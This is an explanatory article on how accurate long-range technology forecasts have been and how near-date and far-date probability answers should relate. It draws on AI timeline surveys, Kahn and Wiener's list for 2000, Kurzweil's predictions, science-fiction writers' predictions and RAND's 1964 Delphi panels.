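# Scored technology forecasts and what they say about near and far dates in AI predictions

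## How far apart near and far answers should be

A technology forecast is a prediction of whether or when a technology will arrive, or how much it will change. Governments, companies and researchers have collected such forecasts since at least the 1960s. Many looked twenty or thirty years ahead, and enough of those dates have passed for researchers to compare the forecasts with events. Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are too recent to check this way. People who make them often give answers for a near date and a far date together, and the two answers are often almost the same.

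For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, forecasters with strong records and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026 how fast the US economy would grow. The median economist forecast growth of 2.5% a year for both 2030 and 2050, roughly five and twenty-five years ahead. Yet the average economist also put a 61% chance on moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, where even "moderate" meant machines that could do almost any five-day freelance programming job.

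The repeated 2.5% could mean that economists expect any effect AI has on the economy to come early, that they expect AI to do very little, or that they never worked out a separate answer for 2050. Choosing among these explanations requires knowing how far apart the two answers should have been, which is easier to work out for probabilities than for growth rates.

### Range and scoring

The range of a forecast is the time between making it and the date it is about. A forecast made in 2025 about 2030 has a range of five years. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), which reviews old forecasting exercises for a philanthropic funder, counts a range of ten years or more as long-range.

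Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated confidence and how often the forecasts come true. For example, about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates 70% likely will happen. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good record if they claimed 50% confidence in each, but a poor one if they claimed 90%. If they never stated their confidence, we can't tell whether the record is good or poor. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters rarely put numbers on their confidence.

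Muehlhauser notes that anyone can achieve good calibration by giving 50% to heads on a fair coin. A stricter measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 90% forecast, which scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

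Brier scores on easy and hard questions are not comparable, which matters when testing whether accuracy falls with range. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav analysed about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, two websites where mostly hobbyists make predictions. Across all forecasts, range and Brier score were almost uncorrelated (0.02 and −0.02). On individual questions, though, people generally did better as the date of the answer approached. The questions with distant dates seem, if anything, to have been slightly easier. A good average score at long range may therefore reflect the choice of questions more than forecasting skill.

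### The constant-hazard yardstick

The probability that a technology arrives within 25 years includes the chance that it arrives in the first five, so the far answer can never be lower than the near one. How much higher it should be depends on the hazard rate, the chance that the technology arrives in the next period given that it has not arrived yet.

The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate never changes. If it is *p* in each period, the chance of getting through one period without the event is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* periods is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. What is left over is the chance that the event happens at some point:

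P(*n* periods) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Someone who gives a 20% chance within five years should give about 67% within 25 years, if the yearly hazard is constant. Twenty-five years is five such periods, and the chance that the event happens in none of them is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. Both figures correspond to a yearly hazard of about 4.4%.

| Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|
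| 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% | 97% |
| 80% | 96% | over 99.9% |

Few people compound probabilities over time in their heads. Tetlock and colleagues use the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. Adding up the yearly chances gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%. In *Cognitive Biases*, a chapter of course notes on forecasting, Dworkin and Steinhardt have students estimate the chance of an earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area within a month and then within a year. A monthly chance of 15% implies 86% for the year, but many people give a yearly answer far from the one their monthly answer implies. *Characters matter*, a study of messages about flood risk, treats the everyday term "100-year flood" as a subtle understatement, because the chance of a flood grows with the period considered. A river with a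 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in thirty years.

Real hazards change over time, and there is seldom any reason to expect a constant one for a technology. The hazard rises when some necessary component does not exist yet but probably will, so a person can coherently give 1% for the next five years and 60% for the next twenty-five. It falls when the money or effort behind a technology is about to run out. The constant-hazard yardstick is therefore only a starting point. A consistent person whose answers depart from it must believe that the hazard changes, and one can then ask why.

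Data from Tetlock and colleagues can be used to try this. In 1988 and 1997 they asked specialists and non-specialists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. They told respondents explicitly that the probabilities were cumulative. On average, the answers rose by 4 percentage points between 5 and 10 years and by another 8 between 10 and 25. Where the five-year answer was 10% or more, most of the later answers were below the yardstick.

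The researchers offer two explanations. People may have adjusted too little from their first number, or they may have been right to think that the hazard would not stay constant. Tetlock and colleagues accept that the second explanation could hold in some periods of history but reject it for 1997–2022. Their evidence is fairly imprecise, so the direction of the shortfall seems more trustworthy than its size. There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the answer scale went up in steps of ten points, which pushed 65% of all answers to zero.

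Answers that rise too slowly can still score well. Tetlock and colleagues mention a forecaster who gives 50%, 60% and 60% for the three dates. By the yardstick, that 50% should rise to 97% after twenty-five years. If the event never happens, the forecaster's 60% gets a Brier score of 0.36, which is better than the 0.94 that 97% would get. In that case the starting 50% was too high, and not compounding it kept the later error smaller.

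### What compressed answers commit a person to

Near and far answers that differ little can be called compressed, which describes the pattern and does not imply a mistake. If the near date passes and the technology has not arrived, the implied chance that it will arrive by the far date is the far answer minus the near answer, divided by one minus the near answer.

A forecaster might give a technology an 80% chance of arriving within five years and an 85% chance within twenty-five. If it doesn't arrive in the first five years, its chance of arriving in the next twenty is 25% (5 divided by 20). The chance of arrival in a given year, if it hasn't already happened, drops from about 27% in the first period to about 1.4% in the second. A forecaster who means these numbers holds a "soon or never" view and must think that something makes arrival much less likely after about the fifth year.

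In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025) that human-level AI would come "this decade or bust", but immediately qualified this to mean a lower probability per year after 2030. Patel argued that developers had been increasing the computing power used in training more than fourfold a year, and that limits on chips, electricity and money would prevent this from continuing beyond the decade. By November 2026 Patel's near-term forecast had changed. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

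The careers organisation 80,000 Hours makes much the same argument in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people.) It argues that if AI that can contribute to AI research has not appeared by 2028–2032, the yearly chance of getting it falls substantially. It also gives very rough odds of 40% for transformative AI in the next few years, 30% for a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% for everything else. If the 40% means arrival before 2030, then the chance for the following six years, given no arrival by then, is 30 divided by 60, or 50%. The yearly chance would then fall from about 15% to about 11%, a much milder drop than "soon or never" suggests. Forecasters who give odds for both near and far dates show how strong a version of the view they hold.

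Low answers should be judged differently. If a person gives 1% for five years and 5% for twenty-five, the answers are only four points apart, but they match the yardstick almost exactly. This person expects little to change, and so must believe that whatever blocks the technology now will still block it in twenty-five years. Arrival in year twenty should surprise them nearly as much as arrival in year two.

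Some reasons for a low near answer do not support a low far one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises economists' written explanations for their growth forecasts. Some economists cited an ageing population, which could hold growth down in 2050 as well as in 2030. Others pointed out that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity. Such a delay explains a modest forecast for 2030 but is, if anything, a reason to forecast higher growth for 2050.

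For a pair in the middle, such as 40% and 45%, the remaining chance is 5 divided by 60, or about 8%. To mean this, a person would have to think that a technology with a 40% chance of arriving in the next five years has only about an 8% chance of arriving in the twenty after that if it hasn't arrived by then. Few people would say so if asked in those words. The more likely explanation is time-frame neglect, the failure to adjust a probability to the length of time it covers. Psychologists call it scope insensitivity, and have tested for it by asking one group about three months and another about six.

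An interviewer can test whether someone really holds a soon-or-never view by asking for the chance of arrival in the next twenty years if nothing has arrived after the first five. Someone who does will give a low figure and a reason for it. An answer of "still about 40%" implies a far answer of 64% (the original 40%, plus 40% of the remaining 60%), so the 45% was never a considered view of the later date. The check is imperfect because the question may prompt people to form an opinion they did not have before.

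### Four patterns that look alike

All of this is about flat probabilities, meaning cumulative chances that hardly rise between two dates. People also use "the same answer for near and far" to describe several other things, and the yardstick does not apply to those in the same way.

A growth rate is not cumulative, so it can rise, fall or stay the same over time without breaking any rule of probability. Even at a constant 2.5% a year, an economy becomes about 85% larger in twenty-five years. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that US real output would reach $43.7 trillion in 2050 at that rate, against $54.7 trillion at 3.5%. The economists' repeated forecast of 2.5% therefore doesn't violate the formula, and judging it requires a comparison with what growth would have been without AI.

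Arrival years can also be close together. Forecasters give arrival years when the question names a probability and asks for the year, instead of naming the year and asking for the probability. Someone who expects a 10% chance of arrival by 2027, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2029 has given three neighbouring years, but their probability rises 80 points in two years. That person is very confident about timing, unlike someone whose probability barely changes from year to year. When the neighbouring years come from different people, they show agreement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that everyone in their forecasting group now thinks it likely that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will arrive in 2027. In August, the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of coming before 2029.

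The last pattern appears only when someone asks repeatedly over the years and the predicted date stays equally far off. This is often a sign of poor forecasting, but a constant hazard, meaning a chance of arrival that stays the same over time, also produces it. If the chance is 20% in every five years, the even-odds date is about fifteen and a half years away, and it will be just as far away a year later if nothing has arrived. A forecaster can honestly repeat the same distance for quite a while after giving wide odds, but not after being nearly certain of "three years". Loose wording can also make a date appear to move. 80,000 Hours quotes Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, saying in January 2025 that such AI was probably three to five years away, and in June 2026 that it was only a few years out. The first estimate gives 2028 to 2030, and the second gives roughly the same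 dates.

### When a group splits

Surveys usually publish a figure for the whole group, and the group's answers can look flat even when no individual member's do. Suppose half the members say 90% within five years and 99% within twenty-five, and the other half say 5% and 23%. Both halves are taking the time frame into account. If the five years pass without arrival, the optimists' answers still imply a 90% chance in the following twenty, and the pessimists' imply about 19%, which is close to what a constant hazard would give.

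The average goes from 47.5% to 61%. The yardstick would turn 47.5% into 96%, so the group seems to have missed by 35 points. The averaged figures also imply only a 26% chance in the later twenty years if the event hasn't happened by the near date. That is almost the same as in the soon-or-never case above, even though nobody in the group believes it must happen soon or never. The average rises slowly because the optimists' near-date estimates were already too high to rise much, and the pessimists give the later years only a small chance.

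One person can be split in the same way, giving even odds to the optimists' theory and the pessimists' theory. That person should answer 47.5% and 61%, and the two answers are coherent. Five years without arrival would then be strong evidence for the pessimists' theory, and would cut the weight on the optimists' theory from 50% to about 10%. The hazard falls because the person has updated toward the pessimists, even if the work has become no harder.

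People who study AI closely can disagree this much. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. The average of their estimates is above 35%, which doesn't match either researcher's view.

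## Futurists' lists: Kahn and Wiener for 2000, Kurzweil for 2009 and 2019

Comparing near and far forecasts requires a forecaster who made both, preferably with odds. Professional futurists have rarely made both or given odds. They usually list things that will exist by some round-numbered year, and a grader can count the correct predictions once that year has passed. The best-known such list appears in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000*.

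Kahn became known as a nuclear strategist at RAND, a research centre that worked for the US Air Force, and co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961. In the mid-1960s he turned from war to long-range forecasting, and the book draws on five years of the institute's work. Kahn and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century", and 25 "less likely but important possibilities". Both lists have the same deadline, the year 2000, which was 33 years away.

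### Albright's eight judges

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Richard Albright (2002) had eight judges grade the list of 100. Muehlhauser (2016) describes the procedure in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. The judges had experience in a range of scientific fields, in industry and in universities. They worked independently and gave each forecast one of five grades.

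| Grade | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bingo | A truly remarkable prediction that has come true |
| 2 | Okay | A good prediction that has come true |
| 3 | Not Yet | It might still happen but has not so far |
| 4 | Oops | Just wrong |
| 5 | What? | Short for "What were they thinking?" |

Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its eight grades averaged 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

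The four forecasts with the best ratings were cheap high-capacity communication at every scale from the home to the world, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers, and a wide range of uses for lasers. The judges gave their worst ratings to human hibernation for months or years, hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for mining and power generation, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

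Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication were right, compared with no more than about 50% in any of the other eight fields (infrastructure and transport, health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, lifestyle). Albright attributes the difference to long-running trends of rising capability and falling cost in computing and communications, which were already under way in 1967 and which a forecaster could extend. That is plausible, but the forecasts in this field may also have been safer, since companies were already buying computers in 1967, while human hibernation, also on the list, had not been achieved. Muehlhauser points out that no one polled other experts at the time on the same 100 items, so there is no way to tell how surprising each one would have seemed.

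The overall figure does not seem to depend much on Albright's panel. Andy Hines, who runs a graduate programme in foresight at the University of Houston, later graded the list by himself and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% had come close. Albright's eight judges, however, differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true, and they disagreed most about loosely worded ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills".

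### How sure Kahn and Wiener were

Whether 45% is a poor result depends on how many hits Kahn and Wiener expected. They gave no probabilities for individual items, but they wrote that for each innovation "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" that it would arrive before 2000, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates".

The obvious reading is that Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 of the 100 items to come true. Muehlhauser finds this a little hard to believe, given how radical and specific many of the items are. He considers a more lenient reading, that they may have meant 90 to 95 of the items each had a "great likelihood", meaning something like 65% to 90%.

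Muehlhauser uses the list of 25 to choose between the two. Kahn and Wiener explained that "less likely" meant "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That gives odds from 1:5 to 5:1, or probabilities from about 17% to about 83%. If everything on the list of 25 was less likely than everything on the list of 100, each of the 100 must have had a probability above 83%. Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener did expect 90–95% to come true and were hugely overconfident. For comparison, untrained people who claim to be 90% sure of answers to general-knowledge questions are right about 70–80% of the time.

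The weakest step is the one from "less likely" to "each above 83%." One list can be less likely than another as a whole even if its likeliest item is more likely than the other's least likely one, and "give or take a factor of five" sounds like a rough margin rather than strict limits. But Kahn and Wiener were too confident even on the lenient reading, and only the size of their error is in doubt. They got about 45 hits, whereas ninety items with a 65% chance each should produce about 58, and ninety-five at 90% should produce about 85, before counting any hits among the few items they doubted.

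Another defence of Kahn and Wiener is that they were not forecasting. They wrote that the book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser replies that it contains hundreds of statements that read most naturally as predictions.

### What a single date hides

The 55 or so failures include things that came a few years late, things that may come eventually and things that never will. Albright's "Not Yet" grade could have separated these, but averaging the grades hides the differences. A forecast that four judges marked "Okay" and four marked "Oops" averages 3, the same as one that all eight marked "Not Yet". A judge choosing "Not Yet" also has to make a new forecast about whether the thing might still happen.

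A later grading could help show whether the failed forecasts were wrong or merely early. If innovations on the list arrive at a constant hazard rate, 45% in the first 33 years implies that about 45% of the remainder, or some 25 more, should arrive by 2033. If hardly any do, most of the failures were wrong.

The list is even less informative about whether Kahn and Wiener distinguished 2000 from some earlier date. They said only that the innovations would arrive "usually long before" 2000. Someone who gives 90% for 33 years at a constant hazard should give about 60% for the first thirteen, that is, by 1980. If Kahn and Wiener would have said 80% for 1980, as "long before" might suggest, their answers for the two dates would have differed by only ten points. An innovation still missing in 1980 would then have had a 50% chance of arriving in the next twenty years, whereas a constant hazard that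 gives 80% by 1980 would make that chance 92%. Or they might have said 40% for 1980 and expected most of the arrivals later. The list for 2000 and the score from Albright's judges would be the same in either case.

### One author and two dates

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil described the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. All the forecasts rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that the price and performance of information technology improve exponentially and predictably. This is close to Albright's advice to look for long-running trends in cost and capability, although Kurzweil applied it far more widely. The first two dates have passed, so we can compare forecasts that the same person made with the same method about ten and twenty years ahead. Kurzweil did not give probabilities.

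Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Of their grades, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. Giving each volunteer equal weight made little difference. Malo Bourgon organised a separate group through Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good works. That group graded more harshly, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

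Armstrong ran a similar exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, described in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020). He told the volunteers to judge only accuracy, however trivial the forecast, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. They had to treat dates strictly, so a forecast of a pandemic "in 2018" would be false or weakly false, while "around 2018" would pass. They also had to ignore the effects of COVID-19, which had just moved many lessons and meetings online, as Kurzweil had expected for other reasons.

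Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 did worse than those for 2009. According to Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), 52% of the grades for 2019 were outright "false", and grades on the false side outnumbered those on the true side by almost three to one. For 2009 the ratio was about 1.1 to one among Armstrong's volunteers and 1.9 to one in the Youtopia group. The 2019 forecasts did worse by comparison with either group's grades, but the size of the drop is uncertain because different people graded the two sets. Even when two groups graded the same 172 statements, their results differed by 12 points.

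Kurzweil predicted much bigger changes for 2019 than for 2009, so his worse record for 2019 doesn't by itself show that twenty years is harder to foresee than ten. For 2009 he expected driverless cars in use, mostly on highways. For 2019 he expected computers to do most of the driving and the law to forbid people from driving on highways unassisted. He expected cables between computers and their accessories to be "disappearing" by 2009 and almost gone by 2019. He made separate predictions for each date, and those for 2019 were wrong more often because he had overestimated the pace of change.

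Someone who had copied Kurzweil's 2009 list and dated it 2019 would probably have scored better than Kurzweil did, because most of the items stay true once they are true, and the late ones would have had ten more years to arrive. As with the forecasts about nuclear powers, a good score on a far forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster thought about the far date.

Kurzweil's misses could mean that things arrive about ten years later than he expects, in which case most of the 2019 list should be true by 2029. They could also mean that everything takes twice as long, which would move the date to 2039. Some items have clearly been late. In a 2020 comment on Armstrong's post, a reader noted that several software forecasts, such as live captioning and translation apps for ordinary conversation, had come true only in the previous few years, and that the carbon nanotube chips Kurzweil had expected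 showed no sign of replacing silicon. Kurzweil also predicted that by 2019 computers would make their own music and art of every kind. That was an overstatement in 2019, but by the end of 2023 millions of people were using programs to make pictures on request.

### From 86% to 7%

Kurzweil's own grades differ sharply from the volunteers'. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 forecasts for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, which puts 86% in the top two categories. In an earlier count, reproduced in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he judged 89 of 108 forecasts entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% together. Armstrong, as mentioned, counted 172 statements for 2009 in the same book, so even the number of forecasts depends on who counts them.

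Kurzweil mostly uses "essentially correct" for forecasts that were late. He argues that the forecasts were "specified by decades (not years)", so being off by a year or two hardly matters. He had expected a top supercomputer to reach 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, and IBM was due to start up such a machine in 2012. He also imagines a computer passing the Turing test (imitating a person in conversation well enough to fool human judges) in 2033 instead of 2029. He would lose his $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, but he argues that he would still have been essentially right, because his critics think a computer will take decades or centuries longer to pass the test, if one ever does.

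This argument has some merit when the dispute is between 2029 and never, but it is much less convincing for the 2009 predictions. If a forecast made about ten years ahead comes true three years late, it is off by nearly a third, which is enough for anyone who planned around the date to notice.

The 86% figure spread widely. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, repeated it in an article that cited a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions. Dan Luu, an engineer who has worked at Google, checked that list in 2022 and found that 4 of 59 forecasts were correct, or 7%. Counting three borderline items as correct would make it 7 of 62.

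These two percentages cover different sets of forecasts, though people often compare them directly. Kurzweil's 86% covers his own 147 statements about 2009. Luu graded a Wikipedia list of forecasts from several books, due at dates from 1985 to 2019. A large share were for 2019, and Armstrong's volunteers also gave Kurzweil low marks for that year. Some of the gap therefore comes from the choice of forecasts.

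| Who graded | What they graded | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 statements for 2009 | 86% | 2%, with 12% partially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| The Youtopia group | The same 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | Roughly a quarter | Nearly three times as many |
| Luu | 59 forecasts for 1985–2019 | 7% | 93% |

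The rest of the gap comes from how the graders interpreted the wording. Kurzweil predicted computers ranging in size from rings, pins and credit cards up to thin books, and rated this essentially correct. Luu marked a version of the same forecast wrong because only the book-sized ones were in use and the sentence joins the sizes with "and". Kurzweil defended his forecast of displays that project images onto the eye by pointing to military units that used them. Luu objected to this kind of evidence in general, since pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999. Kurzweil also cited apps that went on sale in 2009 to support his forecast of telephones that translate speech, but Luu thought the technology of 2010 was basically hopeless. Luu's reading is stricter than most people would use in conversation, but Kurzweil's allows almost any niche product to count as "common".

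Luu also thinks the few correct forecasts were mostly dull. One was that the world economy would keep growing without a global collapse. Another was that cochlear implants would be widely used, which continued a slow existing trend. If only the safe forecasts come true, the boldness of the others cannot excuse a low hit rate.

Other people's scores in Luu's review show how much the choice of forecasts matters. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. The programmer Steve Yegge, who wrote mainly about the next five to ten years in his own industry, got 4.5 out of 9. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 bets out of 23, largely by waiting for others to say something rash and then betting against it. Luu chose Yegge and Caplan from memory as examples of people with good records, so their results are not evidence of how forecasters do in general. Luu concludes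 from the comparison that knowing a subject in detail helps more than having one big idea about exponential growth. Dixon, for instance, was roughly right that phone lines would get much cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them. Albright's advice to follow steady trends can therefore fail even when the trend continues.

Luu's criticism of Armstrong's method is harder to accept in full. Armstrong added up all the volunteers' grades, which gives a share of grades rather than a share of forecasts, and volunteers could skip statements. The problem is worst for 2009. By Luu's count, one person graded all 172 statements, another graded 68%, and nobody else reached half, so the total amounts to about three complete sets. For 2019, Luu averaged the grades for each statement and found that only 3 of the 105, or about 3%, were clearly true. But by the same rule only 32 were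 clearly false, and the other 70 fell in between.

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* (2022), counts the 2019 grades again after removing nine volunteers who had skipped many statements. The number of true forecasts is 3 if the average grade must be below 1.5, 8 if it must be below 2, 6 by the median grade, and 14 by the most common grade. Removing the volunteers changed nothing, which suggests that skipped statements were not the main problem for 2019. Even the highest count is only 13% of the 105 forecasts, so the recount supports Luu's low opinion of the later forecasts more than it supports the exact figure of 3%.

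Kurzweil has postponed one prediction that isn't on the Wikipedia list. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. Luu reports that by 2016 he expected this by 2029, so the predicted wait had grown from ten years to thirteen. Even a constant hazard would only keep the expected wait the same. Luu attributes the error partly to Kurzweil's estimate of the current gain, which was almost half a year per year when the actual figure was about 0.3 worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

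### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Kahn and Kurzweil were famous for their forecasts, so people may remember them for a few lucky hits or absurd misses. Karnofsky, then co-head of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, wanted a sample without this bias. He was arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply was that nobody can say anything useful about events so far in the future. He asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to grade forecasts by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their stories.

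Arb collected 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and searched them for predictions related to technology. It left out their fiction. Contractors graded each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous/near miss. They also rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to base it on). Karnofsky's summary covers the predictions with a range of thirty years or more.

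| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right, counting them as failures | Right among the difficult ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would use the screens of their phones to read documents and look at photographs. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw that satellites would let people do business from Tahiti as easily as from London, but in 1949 he thought robot explorers would be all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein expected an end to cancer, the common cold and tooth decay. Many of his correct predictions were that something probably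 impossible, such as time travel, would not be achieved.

Karnofsky calls Asimov's record quite impressive, Clarke's pretty solid and Heinlein's inaccurate, and the overall record "fine". He admits that this is a judgement call with no benchmark. He says of Kahn and Wiener that claiming 90% and getting 45% shows overconfidence, but not an inability to make interesting predictions with a fair chance of being right. For that reason he did not ask Arb to work out how confident the three writers were. The distinction is sound, but it means the grades can't be used to judge the writers' calibration.

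Luu objects that Karnofsky rounds up, because his main percentages leave out near misses, which should count as misses, along with ambiguous cases. Arb's grades do not separate near misses from ambiguous cases, so the true figure for each writer lies somewhere between the two shares in the table. The gap can be large when there are few predictions. Of Asimov's difficult technological predictions with a definite date, 5 were right, 1 was wrong, and 4 were ambiguous or near misses. His share of correct predictions is 83% if those 4 are left out and 50% if they count as failures.

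Luu would also have excluded some of the predictions that Arb marked "unambiguously right". One was a series of questions about how computers might affect professional sport. Others said that something "may well" happen, or that a trend already under way would become somewhat more important. Arb also described the predictions as usually very vague. Even so, Luu accepts that, after correcting for near misses, the three writers did significantly better than the professional futurists in the Wikipedia sample.

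A small test by Jonny Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, gives some idea of how stable such grades are. Spicer had language models extract and grade the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov, using a scale like Arb's. Ten of the predictions the models extracted matched ones that Arb had found, and seven of those got the same grade. Where the grades differed, the models were generally harsher. One model found between 6 and 17 predictions in the article, depending on the run.

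Vagueness about dates is a bigger obstacle to comparing near and far forecasts than any of this. Most of the three writers' predictions named no year. Arb assigned each undated prediction the average range of the same author's dated ones, so the undated predictions can't be used to tell whether a writer did better at thirty years than at fifty. Very few predictions in the collection had a range under thirty years, and Karnofsky left those out.

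## Expert panels that gave dates: RAND in 1964 and Japan since 1971

Asimov and Clarke also took part in a study that required dates. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer asked 82 people to estimate when dozens of inventions would arrive over the following fifty years. Helmer worked at RAND, and Gordon was a consultant there. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. Gordon explains in *The Delphi Method* (2016) that RAND's researchers developed it to avoid the problems of meetings, where the loudest person can dominate and people are reluctant to abandon an opinion in front of their peers.

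### Four rounds of questionnaires

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people. Of the 82 who answered at least one questionnaire, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 members returned each one.

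In the first round, the science panel listed inventions and discoveries that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the suggestions to 49 items. In the second round, each panellist divided the probability of each item's arrival among a series of time periods. The researchers used these answers to work out the year by which each panellist thought the item had a 50% chance of arriving.

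For each item, they then reported the median year, with half the panel's answers earlier and half later, and the middle range, which leaves out the earliest 25% and the latest 25% of answers. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the middle range was 1972 to 1988.

Gordon and Helmer judged that the panel roughly agreed on ten items, including weather forecasts. In the third round they announced these agreements and invited objections. They also asked again about 17 of the disputed items, and anyone whose date was far from the majority's had to give a reason. In the fourth round the panel saw the majority's date and the minority's reasons for each item, then answered again.

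The dates could move by decades between rounds. The median date for widespread, socially accepted use of drugs to change personality went from 2050 in the second round to 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth, with a final middle range of 1980 to 2000. Before the last round, the panel had read the minority's argument that this would take fifty years or more because research had barely begun and the public would react badly.

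### How the spread grew with distance

Gordon and Helmer found that the range covering the middle half of the answers was, on average, about as wide as the time until the median date. The median was usually about a third of the way into that range. When the median was nine years away, the middle half of the answers would typically run from six to fifteen years. When the median was the year 2000, they would run from about 1988 to 2024.

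The panels therefore treated far dates as less certain than near ones. The middle range is only indirect evidence of this, because it measures disagreement among panelists. Ten people who were each certain of a different year would also produce a wide range.

Better evidence comes from a question Gordon and Helmer put to the science, automation and space panels. For each item, they asked for the year by which it had a 50% chance of arriving and the year by which the panellist was 90% confident it would have arrived. Surveys of AI researchers later used the same kind of question. The 90% year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% year, a gap of about 8 years when the 50% year was ten years away and 24 years when it was thirty years away.

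These answers are the opposite of compressed. With a constant hazard, the 90% year would be 3.3 times as far away as the 50% year. Suppose a panel puts the 50% year 20 years away and the 90% year 36 years away. If nothing has arrived after 20 years, its answers imply an 80% chance of arrival in the next 16. A constant hazard would make that chance about 43%. The panellists must have expected the hazard to rise, which is reasonable for items they had picked as feasible within fifty years, or they may have been too sure that any delay would be short.

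The war panel's answers were much closer to the yardstick. Its median probability of another major war was 10% within ten years and 20% or 25% within 25 years (Gordon and Helmer give both figures for the longer period). At a constant hazard, a 10% chance over ten years becomes 23% over 25 years. This was one small panel, but its members seem to have adjusted for the longer period, unlike many of the people Tetlock and colleagues later asked about nuclear weapons.

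### What became of the 1964 forecasts

| Item | Median | Middle range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | In place by 1969 |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | 1972–1988 | Depends on what counts as reliable |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No power station by 2000, or by 2025 |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests printed in English | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not by 2000 |
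| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not by 2000 |

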